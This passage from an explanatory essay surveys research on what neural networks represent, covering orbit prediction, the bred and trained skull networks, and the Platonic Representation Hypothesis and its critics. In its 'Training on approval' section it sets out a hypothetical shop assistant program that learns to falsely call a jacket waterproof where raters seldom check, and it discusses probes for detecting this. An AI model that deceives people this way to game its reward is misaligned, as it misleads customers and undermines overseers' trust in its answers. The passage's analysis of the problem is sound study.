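The comparison program had an advantage because the force depends on a planet's mass, and the network could learn little about that mass from the planet's orbit. A light planet and a heavier one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. But not knowing the mass doesn't explain why distance dropped out of the formulas, since the network could still have learned how force varies with distance.

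The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet follows a regular ellipse, and a network can predict its next position by continuing the curve. The original task didn't require the network to represent a force, just as the example with states A, B and C didn't require the true probabilities until there was a second goal.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The network's codes for these symbols started out random, so the codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. The network was then like the perceiver in the water example that keeps every distinction but loses the order.

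Training only partly restored the order. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear map from the internal codes to true position accounted for about 86% of the variation in position. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud, which made it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. In smaller tests, doubling the data reduced the unexplained variation by about 55%, and halving the number of bins reduced it by about 60%.

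They then used plain numbers instead of bins, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given long sequences of past positions, and the force, as Newton did, when it was given only the most recent ones. A short record shows little of the ellipse, but the last two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force.

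Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits for at least some of this work, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the network had less to learn. But networks rewarded for the same kind of prediction still represented different things, depending on how they received positions and how many they could use. So we can't tell what a network will represent just from what its training rewards.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

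In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare networks whose outputs are effectively identical. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. Drawing each internal unit's activity in the same way makes the whole calculation visible.

One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Visitors had no fixed target and could change direction whenever something interesting appeared. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it calculated. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

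In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can make the mouth taller or close one eye. In the trained network, the internal pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing any single weight just distorts the skull.

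Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It splits one regularity into separate pieces and mixes up things that should be independent. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 instead of 9 in all three. This suggests that it didn't use the same method of addition for both, though six answers are weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors may disappear in larger models, but argue that the disorder could remain.

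Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce disordered representations too, and they don't claim that selection produces better representations than gradient descent. The bred skull descends from many earlier images, each of which someone had chosen for its own sake, while the trained network had only one picture to match. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the method of improvement from the effect of the variety of goals. It also concerns a few small networks, and earlier research had already singled out Picbreeder's networks for their orderly structure.

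Both skull networks give every point the right colour, but they organise the information differently. No test of which distinctions a perceiver keeps, including Dalla Riva's ecological veridicality, would detect this. The difference may matter when a network has to learn something else. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the orderly organisation to keeping old skills while learning new ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a second training goal meant to produce that organisation in ordinary networks.

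### Training on approval

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. People rate or compare its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. The reward is based on the rater's judgment, which may differ from the truth when the rater is mistaken or can't check the answer.

Suppose a shop's assistant program must say whether a jacket is waterproof, and the jacket isn't. Raters give an honest "no" 0.6 points. They give a false "yes" 1 point if they don't check it and 0 if they do. The false answer therefore averages 0.9 points if raters check 10% of the time, and 0.3 if they check 70% of the time. The program scores highest by giving the false answer only where raters seldom check.

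To do this, the program has to tell waterproof jackets from the others, because a true "yes" is safe even when raters check. Approval training can therefore reward a program both for representing the truth and for saying something false. If raters never checked anything, telling the jackets apart would earn no reward, but the program might still have learned to do so from predicting text.

A probe like the one for Othello could expose this gap if it found "not waterproof" in the program's internal activity while the program was telling a customer that the jacket was waterproof. The false statement alone would not expose it, because a program that wrongly represented the jacket as waterproof would produce the same statement.

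A network can also produce false statements because it predicts well. If a passage begins by arguing that the earth is flat, its most likely next sentence is probably false. A network that gives this sentence a high probability is predicting the text accurately, and its output is not evidence of how it represents the shape of the earth.

A researcher can tell whether the woman on the forest path has a false percept or is making a cautious choice by changing what she gains from each answer. Similarly, when a language model gives a wrong answer, a researcher can change the instructions or the audience without supplying any new facts. If the model then consistently gives the right answer, it already had the information when it answered wrongly.

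## Whether different networks converge on one picture of the world

If trained networks with different designs, data and goals represent things in the same way, this may be because they have all picked up the structure of the world behind their data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and will converge further as they grow and learn from more data and tasks.

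The hypothesis is named after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and text to the shadows, and think that large networks are forming better and better models of the world that produces them. The hypothesis therefore claims both that capable networks grow alike and that what they have in common reflects reality, but most of the evidence concerns only the first claim.

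### Why networks might grow alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to networks that perform more tasks. Dalla Riva's theorem about many tasks is similar, but it establishes only which states a perceiver tells apart. Convergence, as the hypothesis defines it, also requires networks to agree on which things are similar.

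Larger networks may converge more closely. Two small networks may both be unable to produce the best representation and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both get close to it. This assumes that a single best representation exists, or at least that different training goals have similar ones.

The third proposed cause is simplicity. A large network could fit the same data in many ways, but training tends to find simple ones, partly because designers penalise large weights. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks. It doesn't always produce the same organisation, since the two networks that draw the same skull are organised differently. The simplest representation also needn't be the most accurate. For example, an animal with only one need can manage with a representation that has just two colours.

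### An idealised world

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an imaginary world made up of a sequence of separate events, each of which can be recorded by a camera, a written description or any other kind of observation. They assume that every kind of observation is one-to-one, so the same event always produces the same observation, different events always produce different ones, and no information about the event is lost.

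A network receives pairs of observations. Some pairs occurred close together in time, and others come from random moments. The network learns to tell these two kinds of pair apart. It does so by turning each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating a similarity from the two embeddings. With enough data, successful training and a sufficiently smooth world, the similarity of observations *a* and *b* ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

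log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. This quantity is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose that lightning and heavy rain each occur in 10% of time periods. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 1% of periods. If they actually coincide in 8%, the ratio is 8 and the mutual information is 3 bits.

Because each event has its own distinct picture and its own distinct description, pictures of lightning and rain occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them do. A network trained on pictures and another trained on descriptions therefore learn the same similarities, which match the statistics of the events themselves.

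Huh and colleagues say that their proof strictly holds only when observations are one-to-one, and real observations are not. For example, a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and no picture fully conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

The argument also does not determine what the events are, since any one-to-one relabelling of them gives the same similarities. Huh and colleagues allow that an event may be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". On that reading, Hoffman could accept the whole derivation, because networks would converge on the statistics of the icons whether or not the icons resemble anything behind them.

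### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measure representational alignment by checking whether two networks agree on which items are most similar. A vision network turns each picture in a set into an embedding, and a language network does the same with each picture's caption. For each picture-caption pair, they find the *k* other pairs with the closest picture embeddings and the *k* with the closest caption embeddings. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs.

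Here is an invented example with five items and one neighbour each.

| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Orange | No |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Football | No |
| Football | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |
| Yellow taxi | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |

Three of the five items match, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. In general, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items.

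The taxi matches only because the collection contains nothing much like a taxi. If we added a yellow bus and a black taxi, the vision network might choose the bus while the language network chose the black taxi, and the match would disappear.

### The 2024 comparisons

Huh and colleagues first compared how 78 vision networks represented 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours. The networks differed in design, training method and training images, some of which were synthetic. Networks that could do more of 19 standard visual tasks were also more like one another.

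They then compared vision networks with language networks from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A network processes its input in successive layers, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks, and the relationship was nearly linear.

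The highest scores reached only 0.16, meaning that the two lists of ten neighbours shared 1.6 items on average, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

The kind of training also mattered. CLIP, a vision network that learns from pictures and their captions, matched the language networks more closely than the other vision networks did. The match was weaker after CLIP was further trained to sort pictures into fixed categories.

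### Correcting for the size of the networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can seem more alike for purely statistical reasons. Their embeddings are longer, and some measures give high scores even to unrelated embeddings if they are long relative to the number of items compared. Larger networks also tend to have more layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the highest score is likely to be higher by chance.

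To correct for both effects, they shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random picture, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After hundreds of shuffles, they find the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They treat this threshold as zero and rescale the rest so that perfect agreement is still 1. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, an original score of 0.6 would become 0.2.

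They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The table gives the correlation between a language network's ability and its alignment with vision networks. Linear CKA, a widely used alternative to counting neighbours, uses the similarities between all the items, including very different ones.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
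| CKA with a standard adjustment for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, 10 per item | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 per item | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction, every pair of networks still agreed more than chance would explain on both kinds of measure, but only agreement about neighbours clearly increased with ability. The networks also did not agree on exactly how close the nearest items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which things are near each other. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

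Huh and colleagues chose to count shared neighbours after finding only a very weak trend with CKA. They reasoned that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Choosing a measure after another has given a weak result is risky, but the correction shows that network size didn't create the trend in shared neighbours.

### Larger collections of pictures

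Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection, which is not a very select group. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested what happens with a larger collection. They compared DINOv2, a vision network trained only on pictures, with OpenLLaMA, a language network.

| Items in the collection | Score with 10 neighbours | Score with 1 neighbour |
|---|---|---|
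| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Even the lowest of these scores is too high to be due to chance, but the networks now agree on fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the fall, because agreement between networks of the same kind stayed fairly steady as the number of items grew to a million. Two language networks of different sizes agreed on the single nearest caption about 60% of the time throughout. For two vision networks, the figure stayed between 35% and 45%.

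When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, or 10,000 in a collection of a million, agreement between vision and language stayed about the same at every collection size. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently, and that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' study is really agreement about broad categories too. For example, a vision network might sensibly match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language network might sensibly match it with a caption about the same model of car.

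One explanation is that the caption never mentioned the pose. Huh and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that the amount of information the two inputs share limits how far agreement can rise. In a small test, they found that longer captions improved agreement. Koepke and colleagues had another AI model write descriptions of up to about 500 words. Agreement rose at first but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, the networks' rankings of which pairs of items were most similar agreed only 51–58% as well as those of two vision networks.

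Even a 500-word description leaves out much of a picture, and what it includes depends on the model that wrote it. Within single categories, vision and language networks agreed 77–85% as well as two vision networks did. The figure was 84% for the average members of different categories, so the results don't divide neatly into agreement about categories and disagreement about details.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the 2024 comparison with 55 language networks, including recent ones. Alignment still rose somewhat with scores on two of the older measures of language ability. It levelled off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge increased, and the 2024 trend predicted the newer networks' alignment less well than their average did. The researchers used the same vision networks throughout, so vision and language networks might still converge further if both were larger.

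Agreement also varies from picture to picture. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that vision and language networks agree up to twice as much on pictures that different vision networks represent alike. An average score can therefore hide strong agreement on some pictures and little on others.

### Translating between text networks

Networks that work with the same kind of input agree much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program called vec2vec that translates one text network's embeddings into another's. They trained it on two separate sets of a million short texts, one for each network, so the training data never included both networks' embeddings of the same text.

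The program learns to meet three main requirements. Translated embeddings must look, as a group, like real ones from the other network. Translating an embedding there and back must return something close to the original. Embeddings that were similar before translation must remain similar afterwards. A program could satisfy these requirements and still match texts wrongly, but it is unlikely to match them correctly unless the two networks arrange texts in much the same way.

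In one test, the program translated embeddings from a network called Granite into those of another called GTR. In 99% of cases, the translation was closer to GTR's embedding of the correct text than to its embeddings of the other 8,191 texts. Without translation, the success rate was close to zero. With translation, the rate was also 99% on tweets, which were not in the training data, but it fell to 60% on medical records. For translations from GTR to a third network, E5, the rate fell from 84% on the kind of text used in training to 1% on medical records.

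This is better evidence of a shared arrangement than a neighbour score of 0.16, although it depends on the type of text. Jha and colleagues also picked the best of several training runs for each pair, because training was unstable. Their version of the hypothesis covers only networks with the same training goal and the same kind of input, so it doesn't extend to pictures.

### From agreement to truth

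Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the networks would be less likely to agree when they were wrong. Suppose two gauges each show one of 100 quantities of water. They always agree if both are right, but if both are wrong and their errors are independent, they agree by chance about 1% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the odds that both are right, rather than both wrong, a hundredfold. But if both gauges are connected to the same faulty sensor, they agree whether its reading is right or wrong, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

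If two networks shared a sensor like the payoff-tuned encoding of water, they might, with enough training, represent the relations between the colours identically, but neither could distinguish a drought from a flood. Two accurate networks could also represent the same cars very differently, if one grouped them by pose and the other by model.

Hoffman could say that people agree about tables and chairs because they share an interface. Networks that learn from human photographs and writing might agree for the same reason. The possible explanations of the networks' agreement lead to different predictions.

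| Possible source of agreement | What should reduce agreement |
|---|---|
| The same training data | Different records of the same things |
| The same design or starting point | Networks built separately, in different ways |
| Human choices of what to photograph, label or describe | Data that people did not select or describe |
| The same tasks | Networks trained for unrelated purposes |
| The structure of the world | None of these changes alone, if each network still has enough information |

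Networks can agree because they share a starting point. Three of Jha and colleagues' text networks were built on BERT, a language network from 2018. Their embeddings were so alike that they didn't need translating, and the untranslated embedding was closest to the correct text 99–100% of the time. A shared starting point can't explain all the results, though, since vec2vec could also translate between Granite and GTR, which have different origins. Shared inputs alone aren't enough to produce agreement. After their correction, Gröger and colleagues found none between unrelated random networks given the same inputs.

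A vision model can agree with language models without training on human labels or captions, as DINOv2 does. But people took the photographs it trained on and wrote the captions used in the comparison, so both the images and the text still depend on what people notice.

Colour illustrates the problem. Huh and colleagues used how often two colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs to infer how similar they are. They also measured the similarity of 20 colour words using the embeddings of two language networks. The resulting arrangements of colours were all roughly alike, and they resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour.

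This convergence is striking, but the networks may be converging on the human interface. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Two lights with different spectra can therefore produce the same pixel if they look the same to a person. The networks' agreement about colour wouldn't refute hybrid realists, who deny that colours are part of the world.

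Philosophical critics object to the same step in the argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but calls the Platonic claim unmotivated. It argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The mathematical argument partly answers this objection by specifying a definite set of similarities for networks to converge on, though only in its idealised world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls for a criterion to determine what a network's internal states represent. It warns that without one, researchers may mistake accidental correlations for representations of reality. It suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

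### Changing the images and the instruments

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three vision networks of the same design on 10 million images each. They used everyday photographs for one network, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third, and kept almost everything else the same.

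They then compared the networks with recordings of people's brain activity. For each network, they found the linear formula that best predicted brain activity from the network's internal activity, and tested it on images they hadn't used to fit it. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The network trained on everyday photographs was the most brain-like. Size had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison of four networks trained on everyday photographs, a fiftyfold increase in size raised the score only from 0.096 to 0.107.

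The kind of training data therefore affects how closely a network resembles a brain, which supports the view that shared experience explains part of the agreement. But the people were looking at everyday scenes and objects, and these images were unlike those the other two networks were trained on. The result doesn't show that a network trained on satellite images represents the ground less accurately than a person would.

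Astronomy allows a different test, because several instruments can observe the same galaxy. *The Platonic Universe* (UniverseTBD, 2025) compared eleven families of networks on images from different telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope, and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. The results fit Gröger and colleagues' hypothesis about neighbours better than the strict Platonic one.

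UniverseTBD also proposes comparing representations with physical quantities that astronomers use to describe galaxies. That comparison would test accuracy more directly than agreement between networks, since two networks can share a mistake that a separate measurement would reveal. It wouldn't persuade Hoffman, who counts measurements as part of the human interface. The networks also had no extra training on astronomical data before the test, so those trained on ordinary images relied on the same human-made training data for every telescope.

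*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 scientific networks whose inputs are further removed from human sight, including molecules written as strings of characters, the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and protein sequences. Much of the available data on molecules and materials comes from computer calculations that use similar approximations, so networks could also agree because they learned from the same approximations.

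A more decisive experiment would train networks from scratch with unrelated sensors and for unrelated purposes, then compare how they represent the same objects and check those representations against separate measurements of the objects. It should include networks that act, because in Hoffman's theory perception exists to guide action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored convergence in networks that predict the results of actions.

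### What the hypothesis does not cover

Huh and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. They say that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Either could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible. They had also not yet seen the same convergence in some fields, such as robotics. They attribute this partly to expensive, slow robotics hardware, which limits the amount and variety of data.

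They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system with one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut, or even with "effective representations detached from reality". They expect such shortcuts to matter more if energy and computing power become scarce. Hoffman's simulated foragers had one purpose and had payoff deducted for the information they used, so the Platonic hypothesis doesn't predict that they would perceive the world accurately.
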